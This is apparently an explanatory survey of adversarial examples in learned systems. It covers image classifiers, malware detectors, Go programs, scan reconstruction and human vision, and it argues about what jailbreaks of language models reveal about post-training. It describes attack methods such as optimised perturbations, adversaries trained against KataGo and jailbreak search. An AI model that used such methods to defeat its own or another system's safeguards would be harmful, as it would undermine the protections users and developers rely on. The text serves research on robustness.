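# Adversarial vulnerability as a general property of learned functions

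## What is an adversarial example, and what is being argued from it?

An adversarial example is an input chosen, usually by optimisation, to make a learned system give a wrong or unwanted output. A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from fitting a large set of numbers to data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include image classifiers, malware detectors, Go programs and chatbots. Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, each with colleagues, described the effect in 2013, and researchers have since found it in systems that process text, analyse graphs, control robots and play board games.

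Much of the interest in adversarial examples is practical, since people try to get malware past detectors. Some AI researchers also argue that if every learned system fails under a determined enough search, then a chatbot's failure under such a search is not peculiar to chatbots or to their safety training. Whether this follows depends on what counts as failure and what kind of search is used.

### One classifier, three accuracies

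CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 neural network classifies 94.78% of the test photographs correctly. If an attacker can change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, the network's accuracy falls to 0.0%, even though a person still sees the same object in each altered photograph. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) lists both figures, the second from a standard set of four attacks.

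The paper's public leaderboard, also named RobustBench, gives a third figure for the same network, 73.46%, on photographs with common corruptions such as noise and blur, which images pick up in ordinary use. These corruptions are a natural shift, meaning a change in the inputs that nobody has optimised against the system.

The 0.0% can only be interpreted alongside the conditions under which it was measured. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the CIFAR-10 case, the attacker aims for any wrong class, knows the whole network, including its parameters, and must stay within the 8-step limit. That limit is one kind of attack budget, meaning the resources an attack may use. Other budgets count tokens, queries or computing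 time. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks in much the same way in its taxonomy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that success rates are not directly comparable across different threat models or objectives.

Average-case performance is performance over inputs drawn from some distribution. Worst-case performance is performance on the most damaging allowed input. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for a photograph, $y$ for its true class and $L$ for a loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The average-case loss is

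$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]$$

and the worst-case loss, following Carlini and colleagues, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big],$$

where $D$ measures how far the retouched photograph $x'$ lies from the original and $\epsilon$ is the budget. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average-case loss of the CIFAR-10 network is about 0.05 and its worst-case loss is 1. Both formulas average over photographs. They differ only in the maximum, which hands the choice of $x'$ to an adversary.

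That maximum makes worst-case performance much harder to measure than average performance, for which a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough. Random samples are nearly useless for finding rare failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. Testers therefore search for failures, but a weak search can miss failures that exist. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true worst-case accuracy, and it tends to drop as attacks improve. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% accuracy under the standard attacks for the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in its survey. A stronger attack has since brought the same classifier down to 73.10% on RobustBench, where the leading entry stands at 73.71%. Its developers trained it specifically to resist attack, but it still misclassifies more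 than a quarter of the photographs under attack.

### Language models and jailbreaks

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. It follows instructions unreliably, probably because few web pages consist of an instruction and a response that carries it out, and it reproduces the abuse and prejudice in its training text. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of instructions with good answers, then adjusting it towards the answers that human raters prefer, which include refusals of requests that could do harm. A jailbreak is an input that makes a post-trained model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand,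 using methods like those of social engineering, and automated searches have produced others.

In attacks on image classifiers, the perturbation budget limits how much the attacker can change the image, which also guarantees that the true class stays the same. If the attacker could replace a cat with a ship, the answer "ship" would simply be correct. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that attacks on language models, such as jailbreaks, often have no such limit. The prompt can be anything, and whether the attack has worked depends only on the output. The difficulty is then in judging outputs, on which human raters disagree. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) counted an attack as successful if the output contained a word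 from a list of toxic ones, so they had to count a case where the model swore at the user and immediately added that it was joking.

### The general claim, as of 2023

In the same paper, Carlini and colleagues make the broadest version of the claim, that for any trained neural network and any chosen behaviour, it is "almost always possible" to construct an adversarial example that causes the behaviour. They offer this as a summary of a decade of work, much of the early part on image classifiers, where small changes to a picture can make the classifier assign it to whichever class the attacker picks. They did not claim to have shown it for chatbots that take only text. The two existing text attacks they tried on Vicuna, an openly available post-trained model, worked in at most 8% of cases. They conjectured that a better text attack would succeed.

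*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an essay published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI in March 2023, claims that, to its authors' knowledge, no machine-learning system that solves a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Their best guess was that even a moderately resourced attacker could exploit every such system then in existence. Their own team had already beaten a Go program that plays above human level.

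A footnote narrows this claim somewhat. The best defences could largely stop changes too small to see, but they still failed against visible changes that would not confuse a person. The word "non-trivial" also excludes games like tic-tac-toe, where a program can search every line of play and leave an opponent nothing to exploit.

Both statements reflect the evidence of their time, and neither is a theorem. The FAR.AI authors put 20% on somebody solving the problem before transformative AI arrives, 45% on a solution after that, and 35% on it never being solved. By "solved" they meant only that nobody could practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. They drew hope from cryptography, where codebreakers kept pace with codemakers for many decades until ciphers appeared that have withstood attack, among them the Advanced Encryption Standard of 2001. Attacks also worked better on some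 systems than on others. Two years later, Schwinn and colleagues still reported that automated attacks on language models did worse than human jailbreakers, whereas attackers with full access to an undefended image classifier could generally break it completely.

### Existence, cheap search and control

Carlini and colleagues' claim differs from FAR.AI's, and people who cite the general vulnerability of learned systems often conflate three claims. The *existence* claim is that some allowed input makes the system fail. The *easy search* claim is that an attacker can find such an input with modest effort. The *control* claim is that the attacker can choose the system's output, rather than only make it wrong.

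An adversarial input can exist without being easy to find. An encrypted file has an input that opens it, the right key, but the file is safe because searching for that key would take too much computation. A commenter makes this comparison under the post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, which draws the opposite inference about jailbreaks, that they show training failed to instil the intended rule.

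The 2023 paper has a cleaner demonstration, on the small language model GPT-2. Carlini and colleagues first used brute force to collect cases in which some short sequence of tokens was known to make the model emit a particular rare token, which appeared about once in a million tries. Then they ran the text attacks on the same cases. Although every case had a solution, the better attack found one in only 11.1% of them, and in 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. An evaluator who had only the attack results might have concluded that the model was fairly robust.

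A further step is to control which wrong answer the model gives. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes untargeted adversarial examples, which aim at any wrong label, from targeted ones, which aim at a label the attacker has picked. With ten classes, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of nine wrong labels, while a targeted attack needs a specific one. The difference is vastly larger for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different hundred-token answers. Attackers have still achieved this control in some settings. When Carlini and colleagues attacked four models that accept images alongside text by optimising the image, they got the toxic phrase they had chosen in every case.

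Their general sentence claims that adversarial inputs exist and that they can produce any behaviour one selects, but it doesn't specify how much effort finding them takes. The FAR.AI essay gives a rough limit on that effort, the means of a moderately resourced attacker, but claims only that the system is exploitable. Anyone who wants to claim existence, control and limited effort together has to draw on more than one source.

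### The argument in steps

A comment on *eliciting bad contexts*, a post about finding inputs that make an apparently harmless model misbehave, gives a short version of the argument. The commenter writes that enough optimisation over the input can make any language model say anything. It would then be meaningless to define a well-aligned model as one with no bad contexts, because no model would qualify. A reply accepts the problem and suggests asking how likely a model is to go wrong on inputs not chosen adversarially.

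Spelled out, the argument has seven steps. The brackets name the claims on which each step relies.

1. Every learned system that does a non-trivial task well on ordinary inputs has allowed inputs on which it fails. (Existence.)
2. An attacker with a modest budget can find such inputs. (Cheap search.)
3. A language model is a learned system of this kind, before post-training and after it, and refusing harmful requests is one of the tasks that post-training adds. A modest search will therefore turn up prompts on which refusal fails. (Existence and cheap search, for refusal.)
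4. On some of those prompts the model produces the content that the attacker was after, and not just gibberish or an evasive answer. (Control, at least over the kind of output if not its exact wording.)
5. Testers should therefore expect to find jailbreaks whether post-training went well or badly, and a successful jailbreak says little about post-training in particular. (All three claims, and they must hold even for a model whose post-training went well.)
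6. A model's knowledge is also a learned map, from questions to answers. A modest search will turn up prompts on which the model gets wrong what it ordinarily gets right. (Existence and cheap search, for knowledge.)
7. To measure knowledge with plain questions and behaviour under attack is to set an average-case score beside a worst-case one. A comparison of knowledge with behaviour must control for this by putting both under the same kind and amount of pressure, in a matched comparison. (Existence and cheap search, for knowledge and refusal alike.)

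The fifth step is an argument about evidence, and a little arithmetic makes it plainer. How far a jailbreak should shift anyone's opinion depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{jailbreak found}\mid\text{post-training went badly})}{P(\text{jailbreak found}\mid\text{post-training went well})}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that testers would break a badly trained model 99% of the time and a well-trained one 95% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.04, so a jailbreak is almost no evidence of bad training. If testers would break the well-trained model only 10% of the time, the ratio is about 10 and a jailbreak is strong evidence of bad training. General vulnerability matters to the argument because it is supposed to raise the well-trained model's probability of being broken towards that of the badly trained one.

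Which claims must be true also depends on the evidence being explained away. If we know only that some jailbreak exists, it is enough that some input can defeat the model's refusal. If a tester found the jailbreak in one afternoon, it must also be true that such inputs can be found with little effort. If the model then gave complete and accurate instructions, it must also be true that an attacker can control what the model outputs.

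The CIFAR-10 network offers a simple parallel for the seventh step. It scores 94.78% on plain photographs and 0.0% under attack. The same function produces both scores, and the difference comes from the attack. Nobody would conclude that the network knows what a cat looks like but declines to act on it.

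## Which learned systems have been broken this way, and which have held up?

The argument above begins with a claim about every learned system, but most of the evidence comes from neural networks that classify images. Researchers have also tried such attacks on malware detectors that contain no neural network, Go programs stronger than any human player, software that reconstructs medical scans, and human volunteers. Some failed completely and others only slightly, and the attackers worked under different limits.

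### Image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a label of their choosing. For a picture $x$ made up of $m$ values between 0 and 1, a change $r$ and a chosen label $l$, the problem was to

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l \ \text{ and } \ x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

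An exact solution is hard to compute, so they ran an approximate search with full access to the network. They tested networks trained on handwritten digits, on the large photograph collection ImageNet and on images from YouTube. For every picture they tried, they found a misclassified version that was hard to tell from the original by eye. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 pictures was 0.0065, less than two steps on the 255-step colour scale.

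Random noise does much less harm than optimised changes. On the handwritten digits, optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times as large, with a standard deviation of 1, still left about half of the digits correctly classified, although a person could hardly read them. Damaging changes are therefore rare among changes of the same size.

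Most later defences rely on adversarial training, in which developers attack the network while training it and teach it the correct labels for the altered pictures. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench correctly classifies 93.68% of ordinary test photographs and 73.71% under attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it using 300 million synthetic images, as described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it in first place.

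Adversarial training works up to a point, but progress has slowed. An adversarially trained network published in 2018 scores 44.04% under attack, the best entry from 2020 scores 65.87%, and the 2024 leader scores just under 8 points higher than that. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, calls this a plateau in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, and says researchers wrote over nine thousand papers in ten years to get there.

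Larger models and more training data improve robustness, but slowly. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that ten times as much data lowers the attacker's success rate by about 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large lowers it by about 13.4%. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to more than two hundred training runs and estimated that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. Reaching that level by scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations (some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips), compared with a little over $10^{21}$ for their best model.

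The gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack is wider on harder tasks. CIFAR-100 has pictures the same size as CIFAR-10's but divides them into a hundred classes, and the best model on its RobustBench leaderboard scores 75.22% on ordinary photographs and 42.66% under attack. On ImageNet, where the usual attack budget is only 4 steps, Bunzel reports that thirty defended models average 73.12% on ordinary photographs and 46.69% under attack. The defence also lowers ordinary accuracy. Where Bunzel could compare defended and undefended models of exactly the same design, the defended ones were on average 7.9 points worse on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

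All these scores apply to one kind of attack, a small change to each pixel. A real attacker could also rotate the picture, stick a patch on the object or search through genuine photographs for one that the classifier gets wrong. Defences from 2023 still failed against visible changes. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, training against one kind of change can weaken a model against another.

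### Learners that are not neural networks

It would be natural to blame depth, or the sheer complexity of neural networks. But much simpler learners fail too. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper they first presented in 2013, attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Some of the detectors were small neural networks and others were support vector machines, which separate two classes by the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The simplest kind, a linear one, gives each file a score

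$$g(x)=\langle w,x\rangle+b,$$

where $x$ lists the file's features, $w$ holds a learned weight for each feature, and a positive score means "malicious". The gradient of this score is $w$ everywhere. An attacker who knows the weights therefore knows at once which features matter most, and needs no elaborate search.

Unlike with photographs, the attacker could only add content, up to a fixed amount, because removing it might stop a malicious file from working. Biggio and colleagues considered one attacker who knew the trained detector completely and another who knew only its type and features and had to train a stand-in on similar files. They concluded that such detectors are easy to evade. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), which reviews these results, reports that adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to evade the linear detector. It also credits the experiments with being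 the first to show that non-linear malware detectors can fail in this way, contrary to earlier claims. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), an attacker with only a stand-in could still reliably evade the real detector.

Linear image classifiers have been broken too. Szegedy and colleagues tested three on handwritten digits and reduced all three to 0% accuracy. The least regularised one (regularisation holds the learned weights down) needed an average distortion of 0.062, about the same as two small neural networks, which needed 0.058 and 0.065. The most heavily regularised was more robust, needing 0.14, but it misclassified 20% of ordinary test digits, compared with 7.4% for the least regularised. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that people had often taken the problem for a flaw of deep networks, even though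 linear classifiers share it.

Decision trees can also be fooled, even though they have no gradient for an attacker to follow. A tree sorts an input by a series of yes-or-no questions, so a slight change usually leaves its output exactly the same. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) attacked trees and other models with adversarial examples crafted against logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. A decision tree misclassified 87.42% of them and a support vector machine 91.43%. An attacker can also craft examples against a stand-in trained on the target's own outputs. The paper's stand-ins agreed with their targets on over 80% of labels, for targets that included neural networks, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

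There is a positive result for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which store their training examples and label a new input by a vote among the $k$ stored examples most like it. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) showed in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* that these classifiers' robustness depends heavily on $k$.

Suppose that 10% of the examples a $k$-nearest-neighbor classifier stores in some region have the wrong label. With $k=1$, an attacker only has to move the input next to one of them. More data makes this classifier easier to attack, because the nearest wrong example gets closer as the classifier stores more examples. With $k=101$, the attacker needs a place where at least 51 of the 101 nearest examples are wrong. The probability of that at a randomly chosen place is less than one in $10^{20}$, and the attacker has a limited number of places to choose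 from.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved that if $k$ grows fast enough with the amount of data, the robustness of a $k$-nearest-neighbor classifier approaches that of the best classifier the data distribution permits. They also proposed a version with $k=1$ that discards stored examples too close to an example with a different label, and proved that this version is robust in the limit of unlimited data.

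These guarantees hold for a learned function, so "any" is too strong if it covers every learning method under every condition. But they are of little practical help, because they concern what happens as the data grows without limit, and densely filling the space of even small photographs would take far more pictures than anyone could collect. Nearest neighbours applied directly to pixels are also poor at recognising photographs.

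### Go programs

Go is a good place to test whether adversarial examples are a symptom of mediocre performance, and whether a system that does its task better than any human is safe from them. A Go program trains by playing against itself, so it learns to cope with an opponent who is trying to beat it. It also combines its neural network with a search through possible continuations, which would find the best move if it could run forever.

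The FAR.AI team chose Go for these reasons, as they explain in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. In 2022 Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo, a freely available Go program. Their attacker can make any legal move and consult KataGo's network during training, with no added constraint like a pixel limit, and it succeeds by winning the game. The adversary won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

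Ordinary amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. It beats KataGo by steering the game towards positions where KataGo's stones form a ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe until the adversary captures it. A strong amateur later learned the trick and beat KataGo without help from a computer. According to the FAR.AI essay, the attack also worked on two other programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, and a separate team at DeepMind had found an exploit against its own copy of AlphaZero.

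More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attack still worked when the program examined up to 10 million positions for each move, far more than it needs to play at superhuman strength. KataGo reportedly struggles with positions that require careful counting, so the adversary may be exploiting that specific weakness.

If the gap is specific, training should be able to close it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defenses. KataGo's developers had added hand-built examples of the ring positions to its training. Tseng and colleagues repeatedly trained a new adversary and then trained KataGo against it. They also replaced the convolutional network, which processes the board through small local windows, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

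Some of the defended programs could beat existing adversaries, but none withstood a new adversary trained specifically against it. Most of the attacks that reliably worked were new versions of the same ring strategy, so KataGo had learned to handle the examples in its training without learning the general rule behind them. This is discouraging because Go ought to favour the defender, with its fixed rules, unlimited practice games and clear winner.

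The KataGo attack also shows why a report that a system was broken should state how much compute the attack took. Training the adversary took a sizeable fraction of the compute used to train KataGo, whereas attacking an undefended image classifier takes only a few gradient steps per image.

### Reconstructing images from scans

A magnetic resonance scanner takes measurements from which software computes a picture, and taking fewer measurements shortens the scan. The scanner records $y=Ax+e$, where $x$ is the true picture, $A$ is the measuring process and $e$ is noise. When $y$ has fewer numbers than $x$, many different pictures fit the same data, so the software also needs information about what scans normally look like. Classical methods use a simple mathematical assumption, and newer ones use a neural network trained on past scans.

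Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI*, reported that learned reconstruction is typically unstable. They searched for the most damaging tiny changes and found some that caused severe artefacts in the reconstructed picture. Small details such as a tumour could disappear. Some networks produced worse pictures when given more measurements than in training.

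In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) found, by contrast, that standard networks without any special defence held up about as well as total-variation minimisation, a classical method with proven stability that prefers pictures with few abrupt changes in brightness. They too optimised changes to the measurements to maximise the reconstruction error, but they ran the same kind of attack on the classical method for comparison. The result held for both random noise and optimised changes, on simulated problems and on real magnetic resonance data.

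Part of the disagreement is about what to compare learned methods against. Any method that recovers a picture from too few measurements will magnify some errors, so a damaging change to the input is weak evidence of a problem with learning unless the classical method does better under the same attack. The two groups also trained and tested different networks. Genzel and colleagues point to the practice of training on simulated data without noise, which does not teach a network to be stable against noise. If they are right, some of the instability came from a training choice that developers can easily avoid.

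Reconstruction may also be easier to defend than classification. A classifier has to switch from one label to another somewhere, and an attacker can search for that point, whereas a reconstruction can change gradually with its input. Failure is then a matter of degree, and a slightly blurred scan counts as a failure only if a doctor would misread it. Neither paper shows that learned reconstruction is safe in a hospital. But this is the clearest case against the claim that everything learned breaks under optimisation, because optimised attacks damaged ordinary, undefended networks about as much as they damaged a method that learns nothing from data.

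### Human perception

Human vision is at least partly learned, and it appears to have held up, since people usually have no trouble with the altered photographs that fool a classifier. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes neural networks as nowhere near as robust as human vision, then immediately adds the more careful claim that the changes which fool networks do not fool humans. Most of the evidence supports only the more careful claim, because attackers optimised those changes against networks.

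Nobody can run the same attack on a person. An attack on a network uses the gradient, which measures how a slight change to each pixel would change the output. As Carlini explains in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, anyone who can train a model with gradients can also attack it with them, because both use the same calculation. Nobody can do that calculation for a brain, because its wiring and connection strengths are largely unknown and an experimenter can only show a picture and record the answer.

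Trial and error with human viewers is not a practical substitute. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Testing a change to each value, at two seconds per answer, would take about 84 hours and complete only one step of the search. Even that estimate is optimistic, because people wouldn't notice a slight change to one pixel, they get tired, and they sometimes answer the same question differently.

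Experimenters therefore optimise pictures against neural networks and then check whether the effect carries over to people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, optimised pictures against a group of networks, changing pixel values by up to 32 out of 255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Participants saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of patterns to interrupt further processing, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They chose wrongly more often when the pictures had been altered. The same changes had less effect when turned upside down before being added, so image degradation alone does not explain the errors. People are not fooled by such pictures when they have enough time to look.

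Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller. They showed people two versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even when neither showed one. More often than chance, people picked the version that the networks favoured, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps. The changes slightly biased a forced choice but did not make people mistake one object for another.

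Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found a much larger effect on people by optimising small image changes against adversarially trained networks. Changes of the same size optimised against ordinary networks hardly moved people's judgements, but with these changes people often no longer saw the original category, and the experimenters could push them towards one chosen in advance. The changes disrupted people almost as much as they disrupted the adversarially trained networks. Discussing this work, Bartoldson and colleagues note that extra viewing time may not help people with such pictures.

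The same effect appeared on CIFAR-10. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked photographs that their best model got wrong, and named the original class for only about 64% of them. Using these answers and GPT-4's, the team classed 727 of the pictures as invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The 8-step limit is supposed to keep the true class fixed, but it sometimes fails when the attacked network is robust. Without the invalid pictures, the model's accuracy under attack rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

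If people also correctly classified every photograph that the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, close to where the fitted curves flatten out. The study was small and used interested raters and very small pictures. As Bartoldson and colleagues say, the figure does not describe how people would do if the attacks targeted them instead of the model.

In early experiments on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues tested one small network on adversarial examples made for five other models. Its error rate ranged from 2% to 48%, compared with 100% on examples made for the network itself. An experimenter who could use only the examples made for other models would have thought the network fairly robust. Every experiment on people so far has had this limitation, so the results set a lower limit on human vulnerability but no upper limit. The success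 of Gaziv and colleagues suggests that examples made using a better model of the brain would reveal more vulnerability.

It is also hard to define a successful attack on people, because the labels in these benchmarks come from people. If everyone who looks at an altered photograph of a cat sees a dog, the attack could be described as fooling them or as turning the photograph into a picture of a dog. Short viewing times avoid this problem because the same people can correct themselves when they look longer. If they still see a dog with unlimited viewing time, the only evidence that they are wrong is that the picture started as a photograph of a cat.

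### Broken, unbroken and unattacked

Broken systems are overrepresented in the literature this survey draws on, because failed attacks tend to go unpublished. A failed attack makes a weaker paper than a successful one, and it is weak evidence that a system is robust, since a gradient search can get stuck. Biggio and colleagues describe how theirs may end at a point where the detector still flags the file and no nearby point looks better.

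Published defences have the opposite bias, because their developers usually test them first and have little reason to question a good score. Several CIFAR-10 defences from 2019 and 2020 score below 2% under the standard attacks on RobustBench, including two published at leading conferences. A more recent example is MeanSparse, a component added to a network after training. The leading CIFAR-10 model with MeanSparse is the one whose score fell from 75.28% under a stronger attack, and its corrected score is lower than the model's score without MeanSparse.

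Carlini describes an extreme case in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A defence published at a top security conference appeared to make the classifier more accurate under attack than on ordinary pictures, which should have been a warning sign. He reversed the direction of the attack's search by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%. He thinks he can judge a new defence for image classifiers within two days, but does not think anyone yet knows how to do the same for language models.

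*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* divides defences into those that attackers have broken and those that nobody has yet made a concerted effort to break. This is a useful warning, but slightly too simple. The adversarially trained network from 2018 still has 44.04% accuracy under attack, after years in which anyone could try to break it, so that defence is only partly broken. The division fits better where few people have tried. Image reconstruction and nearest neighbours have received far less study than image classifiers, which have been the subject of nine thousand papers, so their better record deserves less confidence.

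Some methods can prove mathematically that no change within a given budget will alter a particular network's label for a given picture, which covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. One network on RobustBench has a proven accuracy of 32.24% at the 8-step budget. The standard attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so a better attack could lower it by at most another 0.4 points. But it classifies only 44.73% of ordinary photographs correctly, less than half the rate of an undefended network.

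## Why does an accurate learned function fail on inputs chosen against it?

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a post on adversarial examples, describes an intuitive explanation for these failures and a difficulty with it. The first solution that training finds will probably behave oddly on inputs it was not trained for, just as a hastily written program can pass its tests and still have bugs elsewhere. However, an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, which may even give the same wrong answer, while two programs written separately in a hurry would rarely share their bugs.

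Researchers have therefore looked for causes that separately trained networks might share. They have proposed the large number of inputs, the patterns in the data, and the way a network fits what it has learned into a limited space. These accounts overlap, but they lead to different expectations about a chatbot's knowledge and refusals.

### Small changes that add up

Take a linear score with 10,000 inputs,

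$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} w_i x_i,$$

where every weight $w_i$ is either $1$ or $-1$, and suppose an attacker may change each input by 0.01. Raising the inputs with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights moves the score by $10{,}000\times 0.01=100$. If the attacker instead chooses each direction by tossing a coin, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about $\sqrt{10{,}000}\times 0.01=1$. Every input changes by the same amount in both cases, but the chosen directions have a hundred times the effect.

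In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explain the failure as the sum of many small changes. If a linear classifier has $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, and each input can change by at most $\epsilon$, the worst change moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. The shift in the score can therefore grow with the number of pixels even if the limit per pixel stays the same. Their linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the range from black to white.

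Designers often build neural networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that this near-linearity should let a single step, computed from the gradient at the original picture, fool a network. Such steps raised a multilayer network's error rate on handwritten digits to 89.4%, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

Experiments have also tested some rival explanations. If the errors came from quirks of individual networks, averaging several networks should remove them, but an ensemble of twelve still misclassified 91.1% of attacked digits. If networks were vulnerable because they learn only to separate the classes, a model that also learns what digits look like should do better, but one such model's error rose from 0.88% on unaltered digits to 97.5% on attacked ones.

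Radial basis function networks are much less linear and respond strongly only to inputs close to a stored centre. The attack gave one such network an error rate of 55.4%, but its average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. These networks generalise poorly, though, and the deeper versions that could resist attack failed to fit even their training data. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that models that are easy to optimise are also easy to perturb.

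The linear account also explains why an adversarial example made for one network can fool another. Networks trained on the same task learn roughly similar weights, so an input change that aligns with one network's weights also aligns with another's. When a multilayer network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an attacked digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption of linearity. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of input space, with a different linear function in each region. They computed every region that a straight line crosses between a picture and its attacked version. Under the strict linear account, the two pictures would lie in the same region, or the slope would at least stay about the same between them. Instead, the line crossed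 many regions, usually more than a line of equal length in a random direction. The slope at the original picture differed from the slopes further along the line by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attack were more linear than ordinary ones, with up to five times fewer regions over the same distance.

A linear function can be nearly flat, in which case small changes to its input hardly affect its output, so linearity alone does not explain the vulnerability. But many small changes can add up when they push the output in the same harmful direction, even if the slope varies along the way.

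A large number of inputs does not by itself make a classifier vulnerable either. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, describes the task of telling all-black pictures from all-white ones, each the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, with pixel values close to $-1$ or $1$. A linear classifier can withstand a change of up to 0.9 in every pixel. The attacker's changes add up over 3,072 values, but so does the evidence for the right answer. In the example with 10,000 inputs, moving the score by 100 changes the answer only if the score was already within 100 of the boundary. This leaves open why accurate classifiers so often rely on evidence that is weak at each input.

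### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

Suppose each of the 10,000 inputs is independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus 0.02 if the label is $1$ or minus 0.02 if the label is $-1$. The sign of a single input matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But the sum of all the inputs averages 200 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time, which is the best any classifier can do.

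An attacker who moves every input by 0.04 against its label reverses the average, and accuracy falls to 2.3%, even though the change is tiny compared with the noise. The attack exploits a real pattern that the classifier had learned as well as possible.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that much of the vulnerability of image classifiers arises in this way. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With labels $y$ of $1$ or $-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

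$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ from the allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0.$$

A useful but non-robust feature correlates with the label in real data, but an attacker can remove or reverse that correlation. The sum in the example is such a feature at a budget of 0.04. At a budget of 0.01 it would be robust, because the attacker could at most halve its average. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the threat model as well as the data.

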